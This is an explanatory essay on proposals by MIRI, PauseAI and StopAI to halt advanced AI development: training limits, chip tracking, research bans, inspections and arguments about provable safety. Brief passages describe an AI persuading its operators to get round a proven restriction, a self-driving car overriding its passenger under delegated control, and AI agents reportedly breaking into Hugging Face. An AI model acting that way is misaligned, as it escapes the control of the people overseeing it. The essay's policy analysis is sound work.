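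Large sites are easy to find. An H100 uses about as much electricity as an average American home, so 100,000 of them need as much as a small city, and the power lines are visible in satellite images. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether clusters of 1,000 chips could be found, and think clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. A hidden cluster of 1,000 could complete a training run at the agreement's limit every 12 days, or one the size of GPT-4's in about eight months. They also estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so a secret project there might not need to divert any registered chips.

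They suggest checking sales records, interviewing technicians, rewarding people who hand chips in, and protecting whistleblowers. These measures would probably expose a company's secret project, but a government could hide its own by not searching thoroughly. Scher admitted that the United States and China might each be tempted to "siphon a bit off to the side" before inspectors arrived, and that outsiders would struggle to verify that they hadn't.

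Inspectors also have to tell training apart from ordinary use. With 2025 methods, chips training a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, while chips running a finished model exchange much less. Inspectors could therefore connect groups of chips with slow cables, so the chips can answer users' questions but can't easily join a large training run. Scher warned that this might stop working if developers got better at training across scattered sites. Chips that report on their own activity would be better, but Scher and colleagues expect secure ones to take another two to five years to develop.

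The draft agreement assumes that existing models are safe to run, as its drafters judged in August 2025. The models of 2026 are more capable, and Mythos is especially good at hacking. Scher and colleagues say that once a model could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would have to monitor its use as well as any new training. That would be more invasive, and perhaps impossible, so the agreement may already need stricter rules.

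### Why the draft restricts research

If governments adopted the limits but did not restrict research, training efficiency could keep improving. At the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues cite, matching GPT-4 after *t* years would take 2×10^25 ÷ 3^*t* operations, which falls to the 10^24 limit after about 2.7 years. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, this would take about 1.7 years.

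After roughly seven years at the threefold rate, matching GPT-4 would take only 10^22 operations, which anyone with 16 chips could do in a week without asking permission. GPT-4 was not especially dangerous, but the same would happen to more powerful models. A model that originally needed 10^27 operations, fifty times as many as GPT-4, would fall below the limit in a little over six years. Scher and colleagues think the halt may have to last for decades.

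Governments could keep lowering the limits instead, but they would have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips. At the threefold rate, a cluster limit of 16 H100s would have to fall below one H100 within three years. Scher and colleagues say that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and that governments might not be able to monitor them and certainly shouldn't want to.

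Progress can also come in jumps, and the next one might come with very little warning. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, about as much as two years of ordinary progress brings.

For these reasons, the draft restricts research into better ways of training general-purpose AI, training across scattered sites, and better AI chips. Governments would watch some of this work and forbid the rest, and nobody could fund, teach or publish the forbidden part. Research on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease or modelling the climate, could continue if it didn't make AI more capable in general. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* version also restricts all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning.

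Scher said people often tell him that a ban on AI research is crazy, and he answers that it is "only a little crazy". One precedent is America's 1946 Atomic Energy Act, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen had worked it out. In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive* from publishing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether such a law violates free speech. The precedent is therefore legally shaky, and it covers weapons, whereas much of the research MIRI would restrict also improves useful products. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

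Checking that researchers obey may be harder than finding chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers, of whom a few hundred are probably essential. Inspectors could interview these people, track where they work, and place auditors in organisations that might be tempted to break the rules. But a handful of people developing a new kind of AI on ordinary computers could easily escape notice. Scher called this one of the plan's "big question marks". He added that the problem would get much worse once AI systems did most of the research, because inspectors would then have to find out whether anybody was using a model for forbidden work.

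### Inspections, sanctions and force

A country that suspects another of cheating would first ask for an explanation. The accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer. If the answer didn't satisfy the first country, it could ask for a challenge inspection, and inspectors would have to get into the site within 24 hours of the order.

The agreement's Executive Council would order the inspection. It would start with two members, the United States and China, and would have to act by consensus. The draft would therefore let either country block an inspection of its own territory, a serious weakness in an agreement meant for governments that don't trust each other. The other version avoids this by letting a majority of a 15-member council order an inspection.

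Scher and colleagues would presumably reply that both powers would be checking anyway, each with its own intelligence agencies. The technical body would have to give both of them all its data. If China blocked an inspection, the Americans would also learn something from that.

If the suspicion proved right, other countries could impose trade sanctions, freeze assets, ban visas or go to the United Nations Security Council. As a last resort, any member could take what the draft calls "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging a project through its computers, seizing chips and bombing a data centre. Countries that never signed would also be targets, as in Yudkowsky's essay.

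The draft puts some limits on attacks. An attack would have to be proportionate, and the attacker would have to state publicly what would end it. The attacker couldn't use it to take territory or overthrow a government. The other members would promise not to retaliate. But a country could attack without the Council's permission, and the Council would review the attack afterwards. Because the Council works by consensus, the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself.

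Scher pointed to the American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 as a precedent, though he admitted he didn't know how effective they had been. The strikes show that governments will sometimes use force to stop a technology they fear, but Iran is not a nuclear superpower.

### When the halt would end, and how to leave

The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift it once alignment researchers had been solving problems for years, experts agreed that their methods worked for superintelligence, strong controls on misuse were in place, and a cautious development project was running under worldwide monitoring. Governments might also want answers to mass unemployment and concentrated power before lifting it.

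None of these conditions appears in the articles themselves. The Council could amend the agreement whenever its members all agreed, so at first the United States and China would decide when the halt ended. Neither could end it alone, but together they could end it too early, even if scientists advised against it and all other countries objected. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* version requires all member countries to accept an amendment, although a simple majority of its council could change the training limits.

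Scher and colleagues admit that even the halt they want might end too soon. If leaders suspected that a secret project was close to superintelligence, they might have to choose between letting it continue and abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

A country could withdraw if extraordinary events had endangered its "supreme interests", a phrase from older arms treaties. It would have to give a year's notice and, during that year, give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It could still face attack afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence. A small country might have to comply, but it is hard to see who would make the United States or China do so. Scher and colleagues point out that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building bombs despite sanctions. They mention stronger options,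 such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters, but leave them out of the draft.

### Why not wait, and what it would cost

Scher compared AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, much as Yudkowsky compares it to crossing a minefield. Scher and colleagues also warn that with every year of delay, more chips spread around the world and governments have more time to build secret data centres.

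MIRI rejects the idea that America should stop alone. It estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. It says a five-year pause might reduce the danger substantially but might be too short. It would prefer an agreement that can last for decades, which leaders could end early if the problem turned out to be easier than expected.

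Other people propose that governments license AI companies, or run one joint international project so that nobody has to race. Scher and colleagues answer that regulators and international bodies don't know how to align a superintelligence either. Another proposal is to build defences against misuse, as people do with most dangerous technologies, but Scher and colleagues expect at least one AI-enabled weapon, possibly biological, to be too hard to defend against. A reader who thinks alignment is easier, or defence stronger, than they do could reasonably prefer one of these plans, particularly given the drawbacks of MIRI's.

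Scher and colleagues are fairly open about the downsides. The world would lose the benefits of better AI, and the AI industry and financial markets would lose money. Scher compared this with the 1987 agreement to phase out ozone-destroying chemicals. That agreement affected a market of about $10 billion, while Nvidia's shares alone were worth $4 trillion when he spoke. Governments would clearly be giving up far more this time, although a market's yearly size and the value of a company's shares aren't directly comparable.

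Inspectors might also learn corporate or military secrets. The United States would lose its lead in AI, though the drafters estimated that lead at only about six months.

Scher and colleagues also concede that governments could abuse a system that gathers AI chips into a few places and tracks researchers. They answer that the present course is worse, because whoever built an aligned superintelligence first might gain unrivalled power, and between one and ten people might control it. That danger depends on somebody solving alignment, which MIRI thinks unlikely, so the argument works best on readers who are more optimistic about alignment than MIRI is. Other readers still have to weigh the surveillance against the risk of extinction. Scher and colleagues suggest that narrow powers, openness and shared international control would limit abuse, but the draft gives two governments most of that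 control.

Other critics think the agreement is too lenient because it would let AI chips go on existing. A country that broke it might need little time to build a superintelligence, whereas if governments destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, a country that cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues chose to allow monitored chips because people get a lot of value from existing AI. They think inspections would be good enough, provided governments act soon.

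### Six stages towards a halt

There isn't enough political support for the full agreement, so an appendix describes how governments might work up to it. Scher and colleagues call this a hypothetical scenario and don't recommend it as a timetable.

1. The American and Chinese leaders make a joint declaration on responsible AI. They promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids, hospitals, banks and elections. Both governments begin to track chips, fund research on verification and talk to other interested countries.
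2. Officials set up secure lines of communication. Each side confidentially tells the other once a year about its most consequential AI systems and where its data centres are, and gives notice before it trains or releases a very large model. Other countries begin to share information voluntarily.
3. The two governments negotiate the training limits, chip controls and research ban, and try out inspection methods on each other.
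4. The agreement takes effect, and the halt begins.
5. Researchers and governments use the time to work on alignment, unemployment, misuse and concentrated power.
6. The world puts the solutions into practice and develops superintelligence safely.

The appendix doesn't name any event that would move governments from one stage to the next. Scher and colleagues say only that countries could take bigger steps as political will grew. The order implies that governments would want inspection methods that work before relying on them in stage four, and solutions from stage five before starting stage six. But the scenario doesn't cover what would happen if the inspection trials failed, or if a company trained something alarming during stage two.

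The first three stages don't require anyone to stop training AI. Governments could spend years exchanging lists of data centres while AI kept improving, which is the delay that Scher and colleagues warn against elsewhere. The early steps would still be useful if they made a later halt quicker to arrange, and some would help even without a halt. For example, a telephone line between officials might prevent a war over a misunderstood training run.

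Scher and colleagues also list measures that governments could take immediately, including tracking chips, requiring AI companies to share important developments with officials, improving security at AI projects, and preparing for emergencies.

A footnote to the version of the treaty on the book's website says that some governments may prefer smaller steps that only keep open the option of shutting down AI development. It recommends against this because the situation is "already clearly out-of-hand", but adds that MIRI's technical governance team is working on proposals for those governments.

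## PauseAI and the demand for a temporary halt

PauseAI wants much of what MIRI wants, including a treaty, international inspectors and a limit on training runs, but it calls the result a temporary pause. It leaves most of the detailed drafting to others and focuses on recruiting volunteers who march, hand out leaflets and lobby politicians.

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, Netherlands, in May 2023, after putting his job on hold because he could no longer ignore the danger. According to the group's *About Us*, it began with a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Only a handful of people took part, Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes recall in a mid-2026 funding appeal, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. Fournes, who used to work in deep learning, now runs the organisation, and Meindertsma chairs its board.

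PauseAI Global coordinates a federation of local groups and national chapters. Chapters choose their own campaigns but must keep to a common mission and message, and the global organisation can revoke their right to use the name. The whole federation spent less than $600,000 in its first three years, and in mid-2026 it had enough money to last until October.

PauseAI US is separate from the global organisation and has its own leadership. Da Rui and Fournes stress that its approach is different, though a reader replied that the public would never notice the difference. Alvaro Cuba, who works for PauseAI US, wrote beneath their appeal that his group believes advancing AI capabilities is "personally and morally wrong", while the global organisation mostly argues about risk.

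### The proposed treaty

In October 2024, PauseAI (2024) called for a pause on training AI systems "more powerful than GPT-4" until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. It wanted every member of the United Nations to sign a treaty creating an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Developers would need the agency's approval to start large training runs and, after testers had looked for dangerous capabilities, to release models.

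Under the treaty, nobody could train a general AI system unless its safety could be guaranteed, if the system met any one of these conditions:

- it has more than 10^12 parameters, or weights
- its training takes more than 10^25 FLOP
- its developers expect it to be more capable than GPT-4

PauseAI added the last condition to catch models that are small but dangerous, though it admits it would be tricky to enforce. Most narrow systems, such as image classifiers that diagnose cancer, would be too small to be affected.

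The agency's power to approve training runs would cover much smaller models than the ban does. PauseAI suggests that the approval requirement might start at 1 billion parameters, a thousandth of the size in the ban and small enough to run on a phone. PauseAI says in its *FAQ* that most future AI models would remain legal. That may well be true, but many of their developers would first need permission from an international body.

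By February 2025, PauseAI (2025) had changed the headline demand to a "temporary pause" on "the most powerful general AI systems". It had also lost patience with ordinary diplomacy, because three international summits had produced nothing legally binding. It wanted a faster treaty process that would involve the United States and China and that no single country could veto. It didn't explain how this process could bind either the United States or China without that country's signature.

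### Where a GPT-4 line falls now

The new wording barely changed the limit. PauseAI kept the figures for parameters and computation, and replaced "more capable than GPT-4" with an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. OpenAI had reported 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023. By Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-4 also took about twice the permitted computation, so GPT-4 itself was slightly over a limit meant to apply only to its successors.

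Many models have since passed that line, and a pause at GPT-4's level could now mean several things.

PauseAI's proposal is most naturally read as a freeze, under which companies could keep running their existing models but couldn't train new ones above the computation limit. The proposal's limits apply to training, and PauseAI's FAQ says almost all existing AI would stay legal. A freeze would have some odd effects. A company could keep selling a model trained with ten times the permitted computation, but couldn't train a replacement with twice the permitted amount, even if the replacement were worse at hacking. It also might not be able to correct faults in the old model through further training. Unlike MIRI's draft, PauseAI's proposal has no separate allowance for further training.

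A rollback would go further and withdraw existing models above the threshold. PauseAI doesn't ask for one, and says in its FAQ that current models are not an existential threat. Its rule on releases could still lead to one, because the rule forbids deploying models with dangerous capabilities and PauseAI doesn't say whether this includes models already on sale. A rollback could not recall models whose weights are public.

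Governments could also set a new limit just above the capabilities of today's best systems. This would be easier for companies to accept, and it fits PauseAI's newer wording. In an older version of its FAQ, PauseAI demanded a ban on systems "more powerful than GPT-4", while in a newer one it asks for a ban on "more powerful general AI systems" without specifying a baseline. But if the limit rises as AI advances, the eventual pause will offer less protection with every year that passes without a treaty.

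PauseAI argues that some future system will be catastrophic, so it puts stopping the next one ahead of undoing the last few. A treaty would still need numerical thresholds, and the current ones no longer match each other well. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and took about 3×10^24 FLOP to train, which puts it under the limits for both parameters and compute, yet its developers reported a score of 88.5% on the MMLU. PauseAI would count it among the most powerful general systems because of its score on a test that is now too easy for much of the field.

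### What "provably safe" would mean

PauseAI's proposed pause has no fixed length, and the group has described the condition for ending it in several ways. PauseAI's *Pausing AI Development Might Go Wrong. How to Mitigate the Risks?* says the pause would last until there is "a broad consensus" that people know how to develop frontier AI safely. The same article says development should resume when "provably safe AI" becomes possible, a phrase that also appears in the FAQ. The federation's charter of March 2026 instead asks for a pause until "binding international safety standards are in place", and says PauseAI doesn't want AI development to stop permanently (PauseAI, 2026).

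Governments could satisfy the charter by agreeing on standards, perhaps in the same treaty that started the pause. A consensus would take longer, because somebody would have to persuade the scientists. A proof might need discoveries that nobody is close to making.

To prove that a program is safe, a mathematician needs an exact statement of what it must never do and an exact description of how it works. The proof shows that no input leads to the forbidden result. Engineers can do this for some chips and small, critical programs. For a superintelligence, they would have to define harm to humanity precisely enough for a computer to check. They would also need to describe billions of weights, along with the people and machines the system might influence.

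Even a flawless proof could fail to rule out the danger. If engineers proved that an AI could never send a message over the internet, the AI might still persuade its operators to send one for it.

PauseAI may mean something looser than a complete proof. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together Chinese and Western scientists, want developers to show that their systems will not cross agreed red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* would accept "rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs". A quantitative guarantee might be a calculation that the chance of disaster is below one in a million per year. Scientists are more likely to produce such a calculation than a complete proof, but companies could also more easily claim to have produced one. PauseAI doesn't define "provably" or say how strong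 the evidence must be.

If ending the halt requires a strict mathematical proof of safety, the halt probably won't be temporary, though PauseAI hopes it will be. The group accepts this possibility, writing that the alignment problem "may be unsolvable" and that in that case nobody should ever be allowed to train such systems. This still differs from demanding a permanent ban because evidence could change PauseAI's mind, although the difference might not reassure an AI company waiting for permission.

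Proof of safety wouldn't be enough by itself, because PauseAI also requires democratic control. An April 2026 version of its proposal would let a sufficiently large coalition of countries veto the deployment of a superhuman system already known to be safe (PauseAI, 2026). They could object to its instructions or to the values its developers had given it. Countries can reasonably want a say over a machine that might affect all of them, but they already disagree about values, and a proof of safety wouldn't settle those disagreements.

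PauseAI worries that a pause could last too long. It cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who fears that public concern might make all AI development taboo, depriving people of its benefits and its help against other threats to humanity. PauseAI answers that a clear condition for ending the pause would prevent this, and that it only wants to restrict the largest general models. However, its pages give different conditions for ending the pause, which weakens this answer.

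A pause could also stop the research needed to end it. Many researchers think they must study increasingly capable models to learn how to align them. PauseAI would therefore let the agency approve some larger training runs if researchers could assure their safety. This could become circular, because researchers might need the larger model to learn how to give that assurance. Small steps under close supervision would help, provided researchers learned enough from each model to justify training the next. If all this failed, PauseAI suggests that people could try to increase their own intelligence with other technologies.

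### Faster chips at the end of a pause

Critics of the 2023 pause letter objected that a pause would create a compute overhang. The overhang would have only six months to build up under the pause the letter proposed, but a pause that lasts until there is a proof of safety could give chips decades to improve.

PauseAI quotes figures from Nora Belrose, one of those critics. Between 2006 and 2021, the GPU computing power that a given sum could buy doubled every 2.5 years. At that rate, developers would get 16 times as much for their money after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after a twenty-year pause. If governments lifted the pause all at once, developers could use the improvement immediately, and their systems might become far more capable before anyone had learned to control them.

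These figures leave out better training methods. If methods also improved threefold each year, the rate that MIRI's drafters cite, each operation would be about 59,000 times as effective after ten years. Combined with faster chips, the gain would be nearly a millionfold. The true figure would probably be much lower, since researchers test many new methods in large training runs, which a pause would forbid. But better methods could still easily matter more than faster chips.

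PauseAI calls the objection a serious concern, although it thinks there are strong arguments that an overhang is unlikely. It would also pause relevant research on chips and algorithms. If that worked, much less improvement would build up during the pause, but it would require a far broader ban than PauseAI's FAQ suggests. PauseAI has proposed limits on chip design, chip-printing machines, and quantum computing, and has suggested restricting the publication of more efficient training methods. Like MIRI, it worries about dangerous training runs on ordinary computers.

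PauseAI's other reply is that nobody should restart until they can build safe AI, including on the newer chips. That is a good answer if the safety method works at any level of capability. An early version of PauseAI's article asked for a consensus on how to align AI however powerful it became, but the later version mentions only frontier AI. The earlier wording was safer, because developers with 256 times the computing power could surpass the old frontier very quickly.

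Politicians might also end the pause before scientists had met the condition. *We're not ready*, an essay on pausing, describes how a campaign for a full halt might produce only a partial one, with a temporary ban on large training runs but no limits on chips or algorithms. Companies could then get around the ban with a method it didn't cover, or persuade regulators to accept safeguards that only looked adequate. Governments could reduce the danger by raising the training limit gradually. PauseAI's reply depends on governments waiting, and its proposal gives them no timetable for restarting.

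### Weaker measures

PauseAI is more open to compromise than its slogan suggests, because it doesn't treat safety as beyond any trade-off. It writes that people must balance the risks of AI against the drawbacks of pausing, and it thinks the risks are already large enough to justify a pause.

Da Rui and Fournes call the pause "an instrument, not our end goal" and would support a better way of preventing catastrophe if one appeared. They say an organised public would also help pass other serious safety policies. But they think a movement needs one clear demand, since few people would march for a carefully hedged list.

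PauseAI supports banning companies from training AI on copyrighted material and making them liable for crimes that people commit with their systems, partly because both measures would slow AI down. Liability would also give companies more reason to make their systems safe. People can support either measure without accepting that AI might cause human extinction.

The chapters have also campaigned for more modest measures. In Britain, 60 policymakers signed an open letter from PauseAI UK to Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, asking the company to keep its safety commitments. In Germany, 152 professors signed a statement calling on the government to support red lines for AI. After PauseAI held a conference at the European Parliament in February 2026, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through Parliament, suggested extending the EU's code of practice to restrict development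 beyond certain levels of capability. Da Rui and Fournes credit the conference with his suggestion, though he may have had other reasons for it.

PauseAI doesn't regard every step towards a pause as progress, because it thinks a national pause, or a badly enforced international one, could let a worse actor reach AGI first. It expects politicians to compromise on whatever it proposes, and hopes that clear and consistent messages will prevent the worst compromises.

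PauseAI has not been very consistent about national pauses. Both versions of its proposal say individual countries, especially the United States, "can and should" pause immediately, but add that countries can't be expected to give up their competitive advantage alone for long. By 2026, da Rui and Fournes were insisting that PauseAI asks for a binding treaty and "never a unilateral pause". These positions are compatible only if an American pause is meant to be a brief first step towards a treaty. MIRI's estimate of a six-month American lead over China gives some idea of how brief it would have to be.

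### The London marches

On 28 February 2026, protesters marched from OpenAI's London office to those of Google and Meta. PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 people and called it the largest protest ever held specifically about AI. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* gives an estimate of 300 at the march's peak, and reports that Pull the Plug, which organised it with PauseAI UK, counted 500 over the whole day. A PauseAI protest the previous summer had drawn a few dozen.

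The marchers formally demanded much less than a treaty. On its event page, PauseAI asked the head of every AI company to support a pause "in principle" by saying publicly that they would stop if every other developer stopped at the same time and independent auditors checked that companies and countries complied. PauseAI hoped that such statements would lead to binding international rules.

Many of the marchers had other priorities. Pull the Plug wants citizens' assemblies with legal power over how AI develops, and a musician told Transformer that he would prefer to license legitimate uses of AI. Da Rui and Fournes say that people who came because of present-day harms ended up supporting a pause "of their own accord". Fournes told the crowd, more loosely, that they had all reached the same conclusion, "slow down", which plenty of people could agree with while still rejecting PauseAI's treaty.

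PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*. They reached 681 in the week that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic, warning that superintelligence could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

Some time after the July break-in, PauseAI UK led another march through London. Yeni Şafak, a Turkish newspaper, reported that hundreds of people demanded a pause in the development of advanced AI and tighter regulation. One marcher, Chris, wanted an "immediate moratorium" on training larger systems until people could do it safely. Another, Alastair, wanted a pause and international cooperation to end a race he thought nobody would win. These demands were closer to PauseAI's full proposal than to February's request for statements from company heads.

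### Protest within the law

PauseAI calls nonviolence a hard principle. Da Rui and Fournes say it will publicly dissociate itself from anyone who advocates violence and refuse to work with them. They give moral reasons for this, and add that an association with violence could destroy the movement's legitimacy if it didn't respond quickly.

PauseAI's leaders have also avoided peaceful law-breaking. ReadWrite's *'Pause AI' protestors are fighting to put AI development on hold* (2024) quotes one who called the group's methods "very moderate" and another who didn't see themselves leading a movement that wasn't "completely legal". They were not considering sit-ins or encampments near AI offices "for now", though at least one volunteer in the group's online discussions thought a sit-in would be justified.

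PauseAI's rule against violence applies to campaigners. It thinks economic sanctions may be enough against countries that break the treaty, but says military intervention might be necessary in extreme cases. This is less vivid than Yudkowsky's example of an airstrike on a data centre, but both positions distinguish force used by states from force used by individuals.

PauseAI works with groups whose tactics are more disruptive than its own. One of them, Pull the Plug, favours direct action, and in autumn 2026 its members interrupted a technology-industry dinner in London with a banner and shouting until somebody wrestled them out. Da Rui and Fournes want PauseAI's marches to look orderly and mainstream, and worry that a reputation for rebellion would damage its credibility. But they also think a successful movement needs radical activists to make bolder demands seem acceptable to discuss,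 as long as PauseAI doesn't have to be disruptive itself.

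## StopAI and the demand for a permanent ban

StopAI wants a permanent ban. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded the group in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2024. Both had belonged to PauseAI, which wants a temporary halt and forbids its volunteers to break the law. Kirchner and Reichstadter thought the danger justified breaking it. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, says she kicked them out (Goldman, 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*).

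### Destroying the models that exist

In a proposal that it wrote in August 2024 and last revised in February 2025, StopAI asks governments to:

- shut down all work on general-purpose AI models, destroy the existing ones, and permanently forbid new ones
- disband any company that exists only to build such models, and the relevant divisions of other companies
- track computer hardware as they track supplies for nuclear weapons, and deny it to companies that try to build general-purpose AI
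- create an American federal agency with the sole job of protecting people from AI

StopAI considers any model at least as capable as GPT-4 to be general-purpose, which would include practically every leading chatbot today. PauseAI and MIRI would both let companies keep running the models they have, but StopAI would start by destroying every neural network that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, including GPT-4. The group doesn't explain how governments would destroy models whose weights people have already downloaded.

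StopAI sets its limit at GPT-4 because that model could do tasks nobody had specifically programmed it to do. It argues that such a model could in principle automate AI research and improve itself into a superintelligence. GPT-4 is now more than three years old and hasn't done so. But StopAI thinks a ban that came too early would do little harm. If five years pass without AGI, it writes, "then that is fine", whereas nobody could switch off a superintelligence that arrived early. StopAI leaves out what people would lose by going without the models for those five years.

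StopAI expects better training methods to make its first limit useless, so it also wants a much lower one of 10^12 FLOP. This figure is almost certainly a mistake. StopAI compares it to the power of Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but Watson's 80 teraFLOPS was a speed, while a training limit counts the total number of operations. At the speed MIRI's drafters assume, one H100 chip performs 10^12 operations in about a thousandth of a second. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each example, so a network with only a million weights would reach the limit after about 170,000 examples. That is fewer than three passes through the set of 60,000 handwritten digits that students often practise on.

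MIRI would let anyone use ten billion times as much computation without permission as StopAI would. StopAI would phase out existing systems above its lower limit, and it knows that doing this quickly could make infrastructure collapse. It would still prefer a quick phase-out because it considers collapse better than extinction.

### What StopAI would still allow

StopAI says it does "not necessarily" want to ban all AI, and it means to spare some tools that work in a single field, but its other demands would ban many of these. It wants to ban all AI-generated images, video, audio and text, and to destroy any that already exist. Read literally, that includes machine translation and the computer voices that read aloud to blind people. StopAI would also let members of a profession vote to forbid an AI tool to keep their jobs. It would ban AI for mass surveillance and censorship, and in any field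 where biased training data make it do more harm than good, such as handling insurance claims.

A small program that looks for tumours in scans would probably be allowed if its makers managed to train it within the limit and radiologists didn't vote against it.

A legislature could pass several of these measures without believing that AI might kill everyone. They are the closest StopAI comes to interim steps, but it lists them as separate demands and doesn't offer to soften the permanent ban in exchange for them.

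### A ban designed to last

MIRI and PauseAI both describe conditions, however distant, under which development could resume. StopAI describes no such conditions and wants to protect the ban from anyone who might later propose them. Members of the federal agency it proposes would need to have expert knowledge of AI, gain nothing from its development, and believe that nobody can ever control a superintelligence. StopAI calls this belief the most important qualification, because officials without it wouldn't do what a permanent ban requires.

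An agency staffed this way would find it very hard to discover that it was wrong. If a researcher found a method of control, all the officials judging it could keep their jobs only if they believed control was impossible.

StopAI will not compromise on making the ban permanent, and it also refuses to accept the risk of superintelligence in exchange for possible benefits. It argues that building superintelligence in the hope of curing cancer or fixing climate change makes no sense without proof that it will stay safe forever.

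### "Safe forever"

The case for permanence is short. StopAI (2025) argues in a press release for a July protest that nobody can have experimental evidence that an AI smarter than all of humanity will stay safe forever, and that nobody should therefore build one. Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. No experiment before a superintelligence exists can show that it will stay safe forever.
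2. If it doesn't stay safe, sooner or later it will kill everyone.
3. Nobody can undo extinction, so developers must prove safety in advance.
4. No evidence could therefore ever justify building one.

*Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), a post by one of the group's organisers, gives the fullest defence of these steps. On the first step, it argues that nobody can experiment on an AGI that doesn't exist, and that mathematics can't replace experiments because nobody can accurately model how a self-modifying machine will affect the whole world over time.

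This premise is true because, even outside AI, no experiment can prove that something will stay the same forever. But engineers can learn a good deal about a machine they haven't built by testing smaller ones, and can then estimate how it is likely to behave. Yudkowsky and his critics disagree about how much engineers can learn about a superintelligence from weaker AI systems.

To support the second premise, the organiser argues that complicated systems always fail eventually. An AGI that ran the economy would also fail, sometimes lethally, and over a long enough period the chance of extinction would rise above 99%. Whether and when the total passes 99% depends on the yearly risk. If the chance of extinction is one in a thousand every year, it takes about 4,600 years. At one in a million, it takes about 4.6 million. If the risk starts at 1% and halves every year as engineers learn, the total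 never goes above about 2%. The organiser concedes that the rate is unknown, so a government can learn very little from the "above 99%" figure about what to do this century.

The organiser has another argument that doesn't depend on accidents. Computer hardware can tolerate temperatures and chemicals that would kill people, and the factories that make it may need them. Parts and programs that get copied more often will become more common, as successful genes do, so over time the whole artificial population would reshape the planet to suit itself, whatever goals its designers had given it. But evolution needs variation that nobody corrects. Engineers can compare a copied program with the original and delete it if a single digit differs, which no animal can do with its offspring. The argument works only if such checks must eventually fail.

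A commenter under the post objected that hardly anyone believes the 99% figure, even among people worried about AI, and that readers who check it will dismiss StopAI as cranks. The organiser broadly accepted the criticism of how the group wrote its press release.

### Whether control is impossible

The organiser supports the claim that checks must fail by referring readers to a list of limits to control by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), his fullest treatment of the subject, asks what it would mean to control an AI. He gives the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop, and describes four kinds of control, each of which makes the car less literal and gives the passenger less say than the one before. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.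 Under implicit control, it waits until it can pull over safely. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order, and may stop at a gym because it has decided that the passenger needs exercise.

Yampolskiy also offers a paradox about explicit control. If someone orders an AI to disobey, obeying the order means disobeying it, and disobeying it means obeying it, so no machine can follow every possible order. This is correct, but it is equally true of people. People mostly want an AI that won't kill them, and the paradox doesn't show that such an AI is impossible.

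He puts more weight on results from computer science. One of them, Rice's theorem, implies that no general method can decide, for every program, whether it will ever do some particular thing. A regulator therefore couldn't check every possible AI perfectly. But engineers need to check only the program they have written, and they can write it to be easy to check. Today's AI models are nothing like that, so the theorem is a problem for anyone who hopes to certify them by inspection. It doesn't show that every design for a superintelligence is uncontrollable.

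Yampolskiy makes a stronger case when he says that nobody has shown superintelligence to be controllable, and that its builders ought to show this before they build it. He goes further and concludes that full control is impossible, but he still thinks research can make AI safer in proportion to the effort people put into it. An agency that hired only people who believe control is impossible would have little reason to fund that research.

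### A standard that nothing meets

An obvious reply to StopAI is that no technology, including vaccines, dams and electricity, has ever come with proof of permanent safety. StopAI can answer that people survived their mistakes with those technologies and learned from them. This is a good reason for a much stricter standard for AI. A company might reasonably sell a power tool that has a one in a million chance of killing its user each year, but a one in a million chance of killing everybody ought to worry people a great deal.

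But evidence might still meet a stricter standard, so StopAI can justify a permanent ban only by demanding proof that no evidence could provide. That demand would also rule out the ban, because no experiment can show that a permanent worldwide ban will be safe forever. Governments might go to war over enforcing it, or a pandemic might arrive that better AI would have helped to stop. If neither building the technology nor banning it can be proven safe, people have to compare the probabilities.

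The organiser comes close to accepting this in one sentence of the post, which says developers should not build AGI unless they can guarantee that the long-term risk is "below some reasonably tiny % threshold". This position is far more defensible. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% can use it to support a total ban today, but unlike StopAI's proposal, it includes a condition for ending the ban.

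### Winning with 3.5% of the population

StopAI plans to get 3.5% of Americans, about 12 million people, to protest peacefully. It chose that figure because the political scientist Erica Chenoweth found that campaigns of that size against tyrannical governments very often succeed. StopAI calls the American government tyrannical for failing to protect people from AI, which stretches the finding considerably. The group has not drafted a treaty or an inspection system.

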